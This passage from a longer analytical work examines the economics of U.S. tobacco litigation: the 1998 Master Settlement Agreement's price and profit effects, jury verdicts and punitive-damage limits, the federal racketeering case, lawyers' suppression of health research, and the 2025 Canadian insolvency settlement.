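The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1 per cent. Estimates for cigarettes range from −0.4 to −0.7. At −0.4, a 10 per cent price rise reduces the number of cigarettes sold by 4 per cent, so revenue goes up.

In a competitive market, the share of a tax that buyers pay is

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

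ignoring the minus sign on demand. If the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 0.4, buyers pay 83 per cent. Their share approaches 100 per cent as supply becomes more flexible, but it never exceeds 100 per cent. An industry that passes on 150 per cent of a tax must therefore have some power to set prices.

Cigarette makers could raise prices as a group, but competition limited how far any one of them could do so alone. A company that raised its price by itself would lose customers to its rivals, so demand for its cigarettes was much more elastic than demand for cigarettes overall. The MSA imposed nearly the same cost on all of them at once. Sloan and colleagues argue that each company could then raise its price with less fear that a rival would undercut it or that antitrust officials would investigate. Because smoking is addictive, companies could also charge existing smokers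 more even if higher prices reduced the number of new ones. *Public Policy and Market Competition* tested a model of cigarette pricing after the MSA and could not rule out that the companies were colluding. This is weak evidence, since the result depends on the model's assumptions and does not show that they did collude.

By a rough calculation, the companies could have kept their total profit unchanged by passing on the whole charge and adding less than 3 cents a pack. According to the agreement, their combined operating profit in 1996 was $7.2 billion, or about 30 cents on each of the 23.8 billion packs in the starting volume. Gruber and colleagues predicted that a 45-cent price rise would reduce sales by about 8 per cent. To make the same total profit on the remaining 92 per cent, the companies had to earn just under 33 cents a pack.

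### Profits and share prices after the deal

Sloan and colleagues compared the five largest manufacturers' accounts, share prices and sales in 1990–98 with those in 1999–2002. For accounts and sales, they extended the earlier trend and tested whether the later figures differed from it. American revenue rose after the settlement and stayed above the trend. Profits from American sales had dipped just before the settlement, then returned to their pre-1997 level. They were also above the trend, but not significantly different from their 1990–98 average. The accounts therefore show that the industry recovered, but they are much weaker evidence that the settlement made it richer than it had ever been.

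According to the paper, $100 invested in tobacco shares at the start of 1999 had grown to $162 by the end of 2002. The same investment would have grown to $112 in an index of the other industries in which the cigarette makers had businesses, such as food, beer and hotels, and shrunk to $73 in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. From 1990 to 1998, tobacco shares had lagged behind those other industries.

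These returns don't prove that the settlement helped shareholders. Technology shares crashed during the period, which made a steady business like cigarettes look good. Share prices at the start of 1999 also reflected years of legal trouble, so investors who bought then did well partly because the shares were cheap. Tobacco shares jumped on the day of the deal but fell the next day to below their pre-announcement price. Sloan and colleagues accept that the companies might have been worth even more without the litigation.

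*Litigation and the value of tobacco companies* (Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews, 2005) tested how tobacco shares responded to litigation news. Bad news reduced returns, so lawsuits cost shareholders money. After the litigation, however, tobacco shares moved less with the rest of the market. The paper estimates that this lowered the companies' cost of raising money from shareholders by at least 2.2 per cent, and attributes it to the shared costs that the 1998 settlement imposed on an industry with few competitors.

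### Less smoking, different advertising and public documents

The price rise that protected profits also reduced smoking. Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption*, used a nationwide sample from 1990 to 2002 to model people's decisions to smoke. They estimate that by 2002 the settlements, mostly by raising prices, had lowered smoking rates by 13 per cent among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5 per cent among those aged 21 to 64.

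Other research suggests the effect varied more, or was smaller in some groups. Levy and Meara, in *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on Prenatal Smoking*, studied 10 million births between January 1996 and February 2000. Earlier estimates implied that the price rise would reduce smoking in pregnancy by 7 to 21 per cent, but smoking fell by much less. *The Effects of Increases in Cigarette Prices on Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* (2015) found that smokers over 50 hardly responded to price. That is hard to reconcile with the large fall Sloan and Trogdon found among people over 65, although they measured whether people smoked and the 2015 paper measured how much smokers smoked.

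Although the settlement reduced smoking only modestly, Gruber and colleagues valued the longer lives it would bring to Massachusetts at about $65 billion by 2025, compared with $4 billion in payments to the state. They caution that this is a net gain only if smokers had not already weighed the danger against the pleasure of smoking. Poorer households bore most of the burden of higher prices because they smoke more, but smokers also received most of the health benefit. In the terms used earlier, the settlement reduced the activity without increasing the care, because people smoked fewer cigarettes but each one was as dangerous as before.

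In 2005 dollars, the tobacco companies' spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005, and their spending on magazine advertising fell from $337 million to $45 million. But their total marketing spending rose from $8 billion to $13 billion, because they spent much more on discounts. Gruber and colleagues expected the advertising limits to have almost no effect on smoking, since billboards and transport advertisements had made up only 6.3 per cent of the marketing budget in 1996. They expected a larger effect from the $1.45 billion that the companies had to pay into a fund for anti-smoking education and advertising.

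The settlements also made it cheaper to sue. Minnesota's settlement required the companies to publish the internal documents its lawyers had obtained, so later plaintiffs no longer had to fight for them. The states had hired private lawyers for a share of any winnings, and a partial count in 2001 found these lawyers had received $11 billion. In earlier cases the companies had relied on secrecy and on exhausting their opponents' money, and the settlements weakened both advantages.

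### The states' stake in cigarette sales

In 1999 the leaders of the National Governors Association promised to spend "a significant portion" of the money on health care, education, children and helping people quit, according to *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004). But the agreement did not restrict how states used the money. Between 2000 and 2005 they put 30 per cent of it towards health, 22.9 per cent towards budget shortfalls and 3.5 per cent towards tobacco control. Tennessee used its whole share to balance its budget. Kentucky, where many farmers grow tobacco, set aside half its share to help them.

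Since payments fall almost in line with sales, a state loses revenue when smokers quit. Some states increased their exposure by selling bonds that they would repay from future settlement money. By 2005 they had raised $16 billion this way, including $4.2 billion for New York.

In 2003, an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading buyers of "light" cigarettes, and the company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. This threatened its April payment to the states, so states that had sued the industry over smoking stood to lose money because another plaintiff had won. The value of tobacco bonds fell by 20 per cent. California cancelled a bond sale, and New York completed its own only by promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

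The states' dependence on the settlement money was limited, however. In 2003 it made up less than 1 per cent of revenue in every state except Mississippi, where it was 1.1 per cent. It also did not stop states from raising cigarette taxes. All but five did so between 1998 and 2008, and twenty raised them by at least a dollar a pack, far more than the MSA charge. A tax increase lowers sales and therefore the state's settlement payment, but the extra tax on the remaining sales can easily make up for the loss.

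### What the companies pay now

The 46 states now receive about $5.3 billion a year in total. This estimate comes from dividing each of two 2026 payments by the receiving state's share of the settlement, which gives nearly the same total both times. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement* (2026) reports a payment of $32.7 million to Nevada, and lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* (2026) reports $94.4 million to Kentucky. If the four separate settlements still add about a fifth, as they did in Viscusi and Hersch's estimate, the companies pay about $6.4 billion a year in all.

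Total payments have fallen because sales have dropped faster than the charge on each pack has risen. The formula raises the MSA charge by at least 3 per cent a year for inflation, which brings it to about 75 cents a pack in 2026, before any deductions for disputed payments or lost market share. New York's payment dropped from $784 million in 2022 to $583 million in 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Actual Annual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States, 1998-2025*. The state spent $39 million of its own funds on tobacco prevention in the 2025 financial year.

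Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, had set aside $2.8 billion for settlement charges by the end of March 2026, according to its quarterly accounts (Altria, 2026). In a note to its accounts, *Segment Reporting*, Altria includes these charges in "cost of sales", the category for the direct costs of the goods a company sells.

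## Jury trials since 1995, in which tobacco companies often lost and stayed profitable

The 1998 settlement left individual smokers free to sue, and many of those who reached trial have won. Douglas and colleagues count 75 tobacco cases that went to a verdict between 1995 and 2005. Plaintiffs won 31 of them, in 11 states. But when Douglas and colleagues wrote, only seven plaintiffs had received any money, a total of $115 million including interest.

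Plaintiffs did better than before because they could now use the companies' internal documents and testimony from former company officials. In 1996 a jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a Lucky Strike smoker with lung cancer. His was the first case to succeed with the new evidence, and the first ordinary lung cancer case to survive every appeal. Brown & Williamson paid him in 2001. The only earlier verdict that led to payment was from 1995 and concerned a cigarette filter that contained asbestos.

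### Counting the verdicts

Altria's accounts include a running count of verdicts in cases against Philip Morris USA since 1999. They separately list the Engle cases, which are individual suits by Florida smokers that followed the break-up of a class action in 2006. In 2018 Marcus, a journalist for the non-profit news organisation FairWarning, reported a count by the plaintiffs' lawyers that covered Engle trials against all the companies.

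| Who counted | Trials counted | Won by plaintiffs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and colleagues | All companies, 1995–2005: 75 | 31 | 41% |
| Altria | Philip Morris outside the Engle cases, 1999 to April 2026: 88 | 34 | 39% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | All companies in the Engle cases, to June 2018: 315 | 168 | 53% |
| Altria | Philip Morris in the Engle cases, to April 2026: 147 | 88 | 60% |

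The lawyers' total includes mistrials, which partly explains why their percentage is lower than Altria's for the same kind of case. Altria's two counts together show that Philip Morris lost 122 of 235 trials. It therefore won 48 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for the whole industry before 1995. Outside the Engle cases, the company still wins about three trials in five.

### The Engle cases

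In 1994 Stanley and Susan Rosenblatt, married law partners in Miami, sued the leading cigarette makers on behalf of all Florida smokers whose addiction had made them ill or killed them. After a trial of nearly two years, a jury ordered the companies in July 2000 to pay $144.8 billion in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court threw out the award in 2006 and dissolved the class, so each smoker or bereaved family had to sue separately.

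But the court kept most of the jury's findings about the companies and gave former members of the class a year to file their own suits. Juries in the new trials had to accept that smoking causes certain diseases and that nicotine is addictive. They also had to accept that the companies had been negligent, had sold defective and unreasonably dangerous cigarettes, and had conspired to conceal what they knew. Earlier plaintiffs had exhausted their lawyers' money trying to prove these points. An Engle plaintiff had to prove that the smoker belonged to the original class, that smoking had caused the illness and, for a fraud claim, that the smoker had relied on what the companies said. R.J. Reynolds is now disputing the smoker's reliance on company statements in its appeal against a $34.5 million Florida verdict over a smoker who died at 38, according to Law360's *RJR Urges Fla. Appeals Court To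 Toss $34M Smoker Verdict*.

The argument that smokers chose to smoke had once won the companies almost every case, and it still helped reduce the damages when they lost. McGuireWoods' *Where Liability Found, Punitive Damages Not A Foregone Conclusion* (2017), an article by a law firm that advises defendants, examines 40 Engle trials against Reynolds from the start of 2016 to August 2017. Reynolds lost 29 of them. In 12 of those 29, the jury put at least as much blame on the smoker as on the company. Juries awarded no punitive damages in half of these 12 trials, but in only about a sixth of the 17 where they blamed Reynolds more.

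Marcus puts the number of Engle suits at about 8,000, while Altria counts about 9,300 claims pending when the deadline passed in January 2008. The companies could not try that many cases, and they gave up their policy of never settling. Liggett settled most of the claims against it for $110 million in 2013. In 2015, Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard paid $100 million to settle the 415 cases pending in federal court, or about $241,000 per case.

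Settling the federal cases cost far less per case than losing at trial. Altria's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts Philip Morris's payments on Engle judgments at about $453 million before interest, or roughly $5 million for each of its 88 losses. The federal plaintiffs settled for about a twentieth of that per case, though some of their cases may have been weaker. By settling, they also avoided the risk of losing and years of appeals.

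The Engle cases gave the companies little reason to make a safer cigarette. Nobody else could join after the January 2008 deadline, and the existing claims were about illnesses that smokers already had, so later changes to the products could not remove any claims.

### From a $3 billion verdict to an $82 million payment

In 2001 a California jury in *Boeken v. Philip Morris* awarded a longtime Marlboro smoker with lung cancer $5.5 million in compensatory damages and $3 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to $50 million, which reduced the total to $55.5 million. In March 2006 the US Supreme Court declined Philip Morris's request to review the case. By then the smoker had died, and the company owed his widow $82 million, including about $26 million in interest accrued over nearly five years.

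The payment was less than 3 per cent of the headline figure, but it was the largest that any smoker's case had produced by 2006. It made up most of the $115 million that the seven successful plaintiffs had together received.

Other large awards shrank in the same way. HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*, published by the US health department, follows 13 punitive awards from the verdict to their final status, including these:

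| Case | Year of verdict | Punitive damages awarded by the jury | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engle | 2000 | $144.8 billion | $0 |
| Bullock | 2002 | $28 billion | $13.8 million |
| Boeken | 2001 | $3 billion | $50 million |
| Evans | 2010 | $81 million | $0 |
| Williams | 1999 | $79.5 million | $79.5 million |
| Henley | 1999 | $50 million | $9 million |

The 13 awards originally totalled about $179 billion and fell to about $199 million, or roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of that sum. (One $25 million award was still under appeal when the department compiled its list.) Four awards of $3 billion or more account for nearly all of the fall. The other nine, which ranged from $15 million to $150 million, kept about 30 per cent of their value. A verdict in the billions is therefore a very poor guide to what a company will pay, while smaller awards are a somewhat better one.

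The largest award since then, a $23.6 billion verdict against Reynolds in 2014, was also overturned. A Florida appeal court ordered a new trial because the plaintiff's lawyers had made prejudicial remarks about the company's decision to defend itself.

### Limits on punitive damages

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case about an insurer that had handled a claim in bad faith, the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to due process limits punitive damages. It said they should rarely be more than nine times the compensatory damages. The *Boeken* jury had awarded punitive damages about 540 times the compensatory damages, and the appeal court followed the Supreme Court's rule by reducing the ratio to nine.

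Douglas and his co-authors doubt that *Boeken* required such a large cut. Under *State Farm*, courts must consider whether the harm was physical or only financial, and whether the defendant acted deliberately and repeatedly. The insurer in that case had physically injured nobody, but plaintiffs in tobacco cases usually allege serious illness or death from decades of intentional misconduct.

A second limit on punitive damages came from the case of Jesse Williams, an Oregon man who smoked about three packs a day from the early 1950s until he died of lung cancer in 1997. The jury awarded his widow about $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages, 97 times as much. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and may consider their injuries only when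 judging how reprehensible the company's conduct was. The Court reasoned that a company cannot defend itself against people who are not in court, some of whom may have known that smoking was dangerous.

This rule conflicts with the economic case for a damages multiplier, which raises awards to the few victims who sue to account for the many who do not. The $28 billion award in *Bullock v. Philip Morris* shows how large the multiplier would have to be for cigarettes. The California jury set compensatory damages at $850,000, so the total award was about 33,000 times the plaintiff's loss. Under the multiplier formula, that would be the right amount if one in 33,000 injured smokers collected damages. The real share was lower. At the 1980s death rate, smoking would have killed more than 3 million Americans between 1995 and 2005, while seven plaintiffs collected, though others were still waiting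 on appeals.

If punitive damages are limited to nine times compensatory damages, a victim can collect at most ten times their loss. That covers the harm to victims who never collect only if at least one victim in ten collects. An industry that pays one victim in thousands still avoids paying for nearly all of the harm it causes.

Still, there is a good argument for the *Williams* rule. If every jury charged Philip Morris for injuries to smokers across the country, and those smokers also sued, the company would pay for the same harm many times. Thousands of smokers did sue in Florida, so a multiplier based on how rarely smokers sue nationally would have been much too high there.

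Neither rule is absolute. After *Williams*, the Oregon courts upheld the $79.5 million award again, and in 2009 the Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal. In *Bullock*, a second jury set punitive damages at $13.8 million, about 16 times the compensatory award, and a California appeal court upheld that amount too.

Judges still make large cuts to jury awards. In 2022 a Massachusetts jury awarded $8 million in compensatory damages and $1 billion in punitive damages over the death of Barbara Fontaine. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $56 million, seven times the compensatory damages. Philip Morris sought a new trial or a further reduction, arguing that plaintiffs should have to meet a stricter standard of proof for punitive damages and that courts should decide on damages in a separate trial. The state's highest court unanimously upheld the $56 million in April 2026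 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

A ruling in Hawaii went further in the plaintiff's favour. The trial judge had cut the $6 million in compensatory damages by nearly half because the smoker was partly to blame. *Hawaii Supreme Court Reinstates Full Verdict For Smoker With Lung Cancer* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state's highest court restored the full amount in August because the jury had found that the company committed an intentional wrong. The court also upheld $8 million in punitive damages and rejected the argument that Hawaii's part in the 1998 settlement barred them.

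### Delay and appeal bonds

Florida courts held only 30 to 50 Engle trials a year when Marcus wrote, and nearly 3,000 claims were pending. At that rate, trying them all would have taken 60 to 100 years. Each trial took about three weeks, and most judges set aside time for only two or three a year. Joseph Rice, whose law firm had dozens of the cases, said this suited the companies' strategy of "slow-walking" the litigation. Many of the plaintiffs were old or ill, and some claims were likely to end when the plaintiff or the surviving family died.

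Delay helped the companies more by keeping cases out of court than by postponing payment of awards. Lawyers who work for a share of the award may wait years for their fee, and the president of an association of tobacco plaintiffs' lawyers told Marcus that smokers outside Florida often could not find a lawyer to represent them. Postponing payment did not make every award cheaper. Interest on the *Boeken* award came to nearly 10 per cent a year, about as much as a company might hope to earn by investing the money elsewhere.

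That may be changing. Individual smokers' cases pending against Philip Morris and Altria outside the Engle litigation rose from 174 in April 2024 to 218 in April 2026, including 94 in Massachusetts and 38 in Pennsylvania.

To postpone payment during an appeal, a company normally has to post a bond guaranteeing that the plaintiff will be paid if the appeal fails. For a very large award, the bond can be a greater threat than the judgment, because the company must find the money before an appeal court can reduce the award. Philip Morris faced this problem in Illinois in 2003, when it needed a $12 billion bond. With the industry's encouragement, at least 33 states had capped appeal bonds by 2006, and in 11 of them the cap protected only cigarette makers. Altria now counts 47 states that cap the bond or require none.

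At the end of March 2026, Philip Morris had posted bonds of only about $15 million. A month later, Altria listed still-pending verdicts totaling more than $120 million, over half of it from the *Fontaine* case. Philip Morris was still contesting that case, and Justice Jackson gave it until 20 August to ask the U.S. Supreme Court for review, according to the docket for *Philip Morris USA Inc., Applicant v. Armand Fontaine* (2026).

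### What the verdicts cost

From October 2004 to the end of 2025, Philip Morris paid about $1.1 billion in judgments and settlements and $245 million in interest. That averages $63 million a year. In 2025, Altria's cigarette and cigar business made more than $11 billion in adjusted operating income, over eight times the 21-year total. Altria also returned about $8 billion to shareholders that year through dividends and share purchases. It paid another $3.6 billion in dividends in the first half of 2026, according to Altria (2026). At that rate, the whole *Fontaine* award, before interest, equals a little over three days of dividends.

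The $1.1 billion understates the cost of the litigation because it covers only one company and leaves out everything Philip Morris paid before October 2004. Marcus reported in 2018 that cigarette makers together had paid nearly $800 million in Florida alone in recent years. The $1.1 billion also excludes the cost of defending cases, which Altria records separately. Altria spent $1.7 billion on defence from 2000 to 2004, and Reynolds spent $779 million. Together they spent about $22 on defence for every dollar that plaintiffs had collected from the whole industry by 2006, though some of that money went to defending class actions and government lawsuits.

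Altria could easily afford the total, even with defence costs included. Its defence spending averaged $343 million a year in 2000–2004. If it were still that high, defence and payments to plaintiffs would together cost about $400 million a year, or less than 4 per cent of what the smoking business earned in 2025. Altria recorded $3.0 billion for its settlements with the states that year, compared with $55 million for judgments and settlements in smokers' and certain other cases.

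One advantage of jury awards over the charge on each pack is that they depend on injury. A safer cigarette would eventually make fewer people ill and lead to fewer claims, but the savings would be small and slow to arrive. If Philip Morris had halved the danger of its cigarettes, and this had halved both the awards and its legal fees, it would have saved about $200 million a year, but probably not for decades, because smoking usually takes that long to cause cancer. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $200 million saved in twenty years is worth about $30 million today.

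A company could reduce future claims much more cheaply by openly admitting that cigarettes kill, while selling the same cigarettes. Many of the punitive awards were for hiding the danger, and smokers who have read warnings all their lives find it harder to argue that a company deceived them.

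## The federal racketeering case and the Canadian insolvency

In September 1999, ten months after the state settlement, the US government sued the leading cigarette makers for deceiving the public about smoking. It also sought to recover what it had spent on smokers' medical care, but Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed that claim a year later. The remaining claims relied on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 mainly for use against organised crime. To win, the government had to prove that the companies had worked together in a scheme to defraud the public and were likely to continue.

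### The fraud findings and the claim to past profits

Kessler heard the case without a jury between September 2004 and June 2005. JURIST's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009) counts 84 witnesses who testified in court, 162 who gave written testimony, and 14,000 documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Kessler barred eleven senior Philip Morris executives from testifying at the trial because they had broken a court order to preserve documents, and fined the company $250,000 for each of them.

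In August 2006 she issued a 1,653-page ruling. She found that for more than 50 years the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that they had manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted, misled people about light cigarettes so that they would not quit, and destroyed documents. Liggett was the only cigarette maker on trial that she did not hold liable.

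The ruling cost the companies little, because the government had already lost its claim to $280 billion of their past profits, about 39 times the four largest companies' combined operating profit in 1996. RICO allows judges to issue orders that "prevent and restrain" violations. In February 2005, halfway through the trial, an appeals court decided that this covers only future fraud, and that taking past profits would punish past fraud. If an order were allowed simply because it discouraged future fraud, the words "prevent and restrain" would hardly limit what a judge could order, since any sufficiently severe penalty discourages fraud, including the loss of past profits.

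The government then asked for a 25-year, $130 billion programme to help smokers quit. As the trial closed, political appointees at the Justice Department ordered its lawyers to cut the request to $14.5 billion. Anti-smoking groups proposed up to $108 billion. Kessler concluded that the appeal court's decision prevented her from ordering any of it.

The government based its $280 billion claim on the companies' profits, whereas most claims against cigarette makers were based on the harm they had done. Basing the claim on profits makes sense if the aim is to forbid fraud rather than to allow it as long as companies pay for the harm. The threat of losing those profits would have given companies a reason to be honest about cigarettes, but not to make them safer.

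### Corrective statements, eleven years late

Kessler ordered the companies to commit no further fraud and to stop calling cigarettes "light", "mild" or "low tar". They had to pay the government's legal costs, give it detailed marketing data for 10 years and keep their litigation documents public for 15, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* explains. They also had to publish corrective statements about addiction, low-tar cigarettes, second-hand smoke, the diseases that smoking causes and the way they designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that the order required weekly prime-time television commercials for a year and full-page advertisements in 35 newspapers.

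The orders were due to take effect on 1 January 2007, but an appeal court suspended them two months earlier. It upheld almost all of them in May 2009, and the Supreme Court refused to hear further appeals in June 2010. Low-tar cigarettes had made up more than four-fifths of American sales in 2005, so the suspension let the companies keep misleading names on much of what they sold for another three and a half years. Congress's own ban on the same words also took effect in June 2010.

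The corrective statements took much longer. The government and the anti-smoking groups proposed wording in October 2006 and were still filing briefs about it six years later, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Filings by Government and Public Health Intervenors*. In November 2012 the court chose a text, reproduced by Public Citizen, that began by saying the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". The companies appealed, and in 2015 the appeal court removed those words because they, too, concerned past conduct. Newspapers and television stations first carried the statements in November 2017, nearly eleven years after the original date. Appeals against the main ruling took up three and a half of those years, and disputes over the statements took up most of the rest.

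### How lawyers came to control research

Kessler also found that the companies had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", partly to protect themselves against smokers' lawsuits, according to a finding quoted in *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009). Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her criticism of the industry's lawyers for telling scientists which research they should and should not do.

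The companies' internal documents, many of them public because of the state settlements, show the lawyers' reasoning. Givelber describes a 1966 meeting at American Tobacco, where a company lawyer explained why its scientists should leave research on disease to others. An outside researcher had produced tumours in mice by painting their backs with condensed smoke. She said that if the company ran a similar experiment, its opponents would call this an admission that such experiments were meaningful. She also said juries might dismiss the company's research as "paltry" beside the scale of the cancer problem.

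Reynolds closed its animal laboratory, known as the "mouse house", in 1970 after five years. One of its scientists said the company did not want to collect information that might damage it. Managers said an industry research body could do the work more efficiently, and a toxicologist hired by Reynolds's lawyers in 1985 blamed poor management and overspending. The scientist's explanation is more convincing because people at other companies described the same pressure. Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris, wrote that the industry's scientists had not been permitted to contribute "because of the liability suit situation".

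By 1980 lawyers were also controlling how marketing staff talked about health. Samuel Witt, a lawyer at Reynolds, told them that "product liability" was the reason they could not reassure worried smokers. His list of forbidden actions included selling "a safer, better, smarter cigarette" and acknowledging that a health problem existed. In the same year, an internal paper at British American Tobacco (BAT) proposed admitting that smoking probably harmed a small percentage of heavy smokers. The paper attributed the existing policy to "the severe constraint of the American legal position". The chief scientist at Reynolds tried to talk BAT out of the change, and BAT went on denying that anyone had proved smoking harmful.

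In *Pritchard v. Liggett & Myers* (1961), a federal appeal court accepted that a cigarette maker could be negligent for failing to test its product, so staying ignorant did not obviously protect a company from liability. But once every packet carried a warning, the companies could argue that smokers knew as much about the danger as the companies did, and discoveries in their own laboratories could only weaken that argument.

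### Safer designs that never reached smokers

The evidence that companies also held back safer cigarettes is more mixed. Liggett is the clearest case. It worked on a less toxic cigarette from 1955 and had one ready to sell in 1979, but a leading researcher there said it dropped the project on its lawyers' advice. Jones Day, a law firm working for Reynolds, gave a similar account in an internal memorandum, writing that Liggett had feared lawsuits and come under pressure from competitors, and had then used its patent to stop others from making the cigarette.

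Companies also resisted making cigarettes that go out when nobody is puffing on them, which would have prevented house fires. A BAT document from 1983 records that the Tobacco Institute had decided not to work actively on such a cigarette "for product liability reasons". Cost may have mattered too, since Reynolds estimated in 1988 that it would need $200 million to $300 million in new facilities. Technical difficulty was not the obstacle, since New York made these cigarettes compulsory in 2004 and the other states followed within several years.

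Reynolds spent much of the 1980s developing Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. The company went ahead despite the risk that earlier customers would use Premier as evidence that it should have made such a cigarette sooner, and its lawyers prepared arguments against that claim. Reynolds test-marketed Premier in 1988 and withdrew it the following year. Smokers disliked the taste, and the American Medical Association led a campaign for the government to regulate Premier as a drug-delivery device. Reynolds also had trouble explaining why anyone should buy it, because calling it safer would have implied that the company's other cigarettes were dangerous.

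Light cigarettes sold far better but were no safer, because smokers made up for the lower tar and nicotine by inhaling harder. Givelber thinks legal caution may have done slight good here, since lawyers stopped the companies from openly advertising these cigarettes as healthier. That seems too generous, because a year after he wrote, Kessler found that the companies used words such as "light" to imply the same false claim.

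Kessler's *Memorandum Opinion* of July 2004 allowed the government to take to trial its claim that the companies had suppressed less hazardous cigarettes. After hearing the evidence, she ruled that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market such cigarettes.

Cummings, Brown and Douglas (2006), in *Consumer acceptable risk*, examined the companies' opening statements in four trials from around 2000, including *Engle* and *Boeken*. The companies argued that nothing they had done had made cigarettes more dangerous or kept anyone from quitting, and that they had spent heavily trying to make the safest cigarette smokers would accept. Cummings and his co-authors, who had all worked for people suing the industry, suggest that plaintiffs should reply that the new designs discouraged people from quitting by making smoking more acceptable. Premier supports the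 companies' claim to have spent money on safer designs, while Liggett's abandoned cigarette counts against it. Witt had not wanted work on safer cigarettes mentioned in company files, but by the time of these trials it had become part of the defence.

Tobacco companies in Britain had much less to fear from smokers' lawsuits, because a plaintiff who loses there has to pay the winner's legal costs. Yet they also denied that smoking caused disease. As late as 2003, the chief executive of Imperial Tobacco testified that he did not know whether cigarettes caused cancer. This suggests that companies had other reasons for denial, such as keeping their customers. British American Tobacco's denials are poor evidence of this, because it owned Brown & Williamson and could hardly admit in London what its subsidiary was denying in American courts.

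Lawsuits therefore discouraged research into the harm, and probably helped keep Liggett's cigarette and the fire-safe cigarette off the market. It is less clear that they made cigarettes more dangerous overall. Givelber thinks they probably did not, because nobody had found a way to make burning tobacco safe, and because the companies' fear of regulation and of alarming their customers encouraged the same caution. There is also little sign that lawsuits made cigarettes safer, which is unsurprising while the companies were paying smokers nothing.

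### The Quebec judgment and the Canadian plan

The cigarette makers could pay every American judgment that survived appeal, but a Canadian judgment was too large for them. In 1998 an anti-smoking organisation and a smoker named Jean-Yves Blais began a class action on behalf of people in Quebec whom smoking had made ill. In March 2019 the province's appeal court upheld an award of about C$13.5 billion (Eisenhauer, Schwartz and colleagues, *Perspective on Cancer Control*, 2022). The defendants were Imperial Tobacco Canada (owned by BAT), Rothmans, Benson & Hedges (owned by Philip Morris International) and JTI-Macdonald (owned by Japan Tobacco).

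That month the three companies obtained protection under the Companies' Creditors Arrangement Act, which lets an insolvent company keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors. This froze the Quebec award and lawsuits by all ten provinces, which were claiming more than C$500 billion in health care costs. All claims against the companies totalled nearly C$1 trillion, according to Insolvency Insider's *The Canadian Tobacco Industry CCAA Proceedings*.

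The negotiations lasted nearly six years. Creditors voted unanimously for a C$32.5 billion plan on 12 December 2024, and an Ontario court approved it on 6 March 2025. It took effect on 29 August 2025, according to *It's official!* (2025), a post on a blog that followed the case.

| Claimants | Claimed or awarded | Amount under the plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec class action | C$13.5 billion (court award) | about C$4.3 billion | about 32% |
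| Provinces and territories | more than C$500 billion (provinces only) | about C$24 billion | less than 5% |
| All claimants | close to C$1 trillion | C$32.5 billion | about 3% |

The percentages do not measure how much of the harm the companies paid for, because the provinces had not proved their claims at trial. The percentages also overstate the value of the payments, because most of the money is due later. The companies paid about C$13 billion upfront according to Insolvency Insider, though Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Judge Grants Recognition to $23B Canadian Tobacco Settlement* gives C$12 billion. If they pay the remaining C$19.5 billion evenly over twenty years, that sum is worth only about C$8 billion today at a 10 per cent annual discount rate. Insurers contributed almost nothing, with Imperial recovering about C$3 million from five of them.

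The provinces and territories began receiving money at the end of August 2025, according to Davies' *Historic Tobacco Industry CCAA Plans Implemented*. The Quebec smokers were still waiting more than a year later. *Des victimes du tabac au Québec* (Gravel, 2026) reports that their lawyers had expected 50,000 to 60,000 claims but received 85,000 by the end of August 2026, and that the administrator had accepted about 11,000 by late October. On 23 October, about a month after Blais's widow died, the lawyers asked the courts to pay each successful claimant half the money within 30 days of a decision, rather than make everyone wait until the process ended. They said many claimants were in poor health and some were dying.

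The lawyers' fee of C$901 million comes out of the class's share. That leaves about C$3.4 billion for the smokers and their heirs, or an average of C$40,000 per claim if all 85,000 succeed. The plan allows up to C$100,000 per person. The court ordered the lawyers to hold back C$50 million of their fee in case the money runs short.

### Why the claimants needed cigarette sales

The Quebec smokers could not simply collect the C$13.5 billion they had won. Even after six more years of sales, the companies had slightly less cash than that. If the companies had closed, the smokers would have shared whatever was left with the provinces and the other claimants. If C$13 billion had been available to pay C$1 trillion of claims, and the courts had accepted every claim in full, each claimant would have received 1.3 cents on the dollar, and the Quebec class about C$175 million. The courts might have reduced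 the provinces' claims, but the smokers still had good reason to prefer C$4.3 billion from companies that stayed in business.

The provinces will depend on the companies' profits for much longer. About 60 per cent of the settlement has to come from the companies' future earnings, and the plan ties these payments to their after-tax income. If profits fall because Canadians give up smoking, the provinces will wait longer for their money and may not receive all of it.

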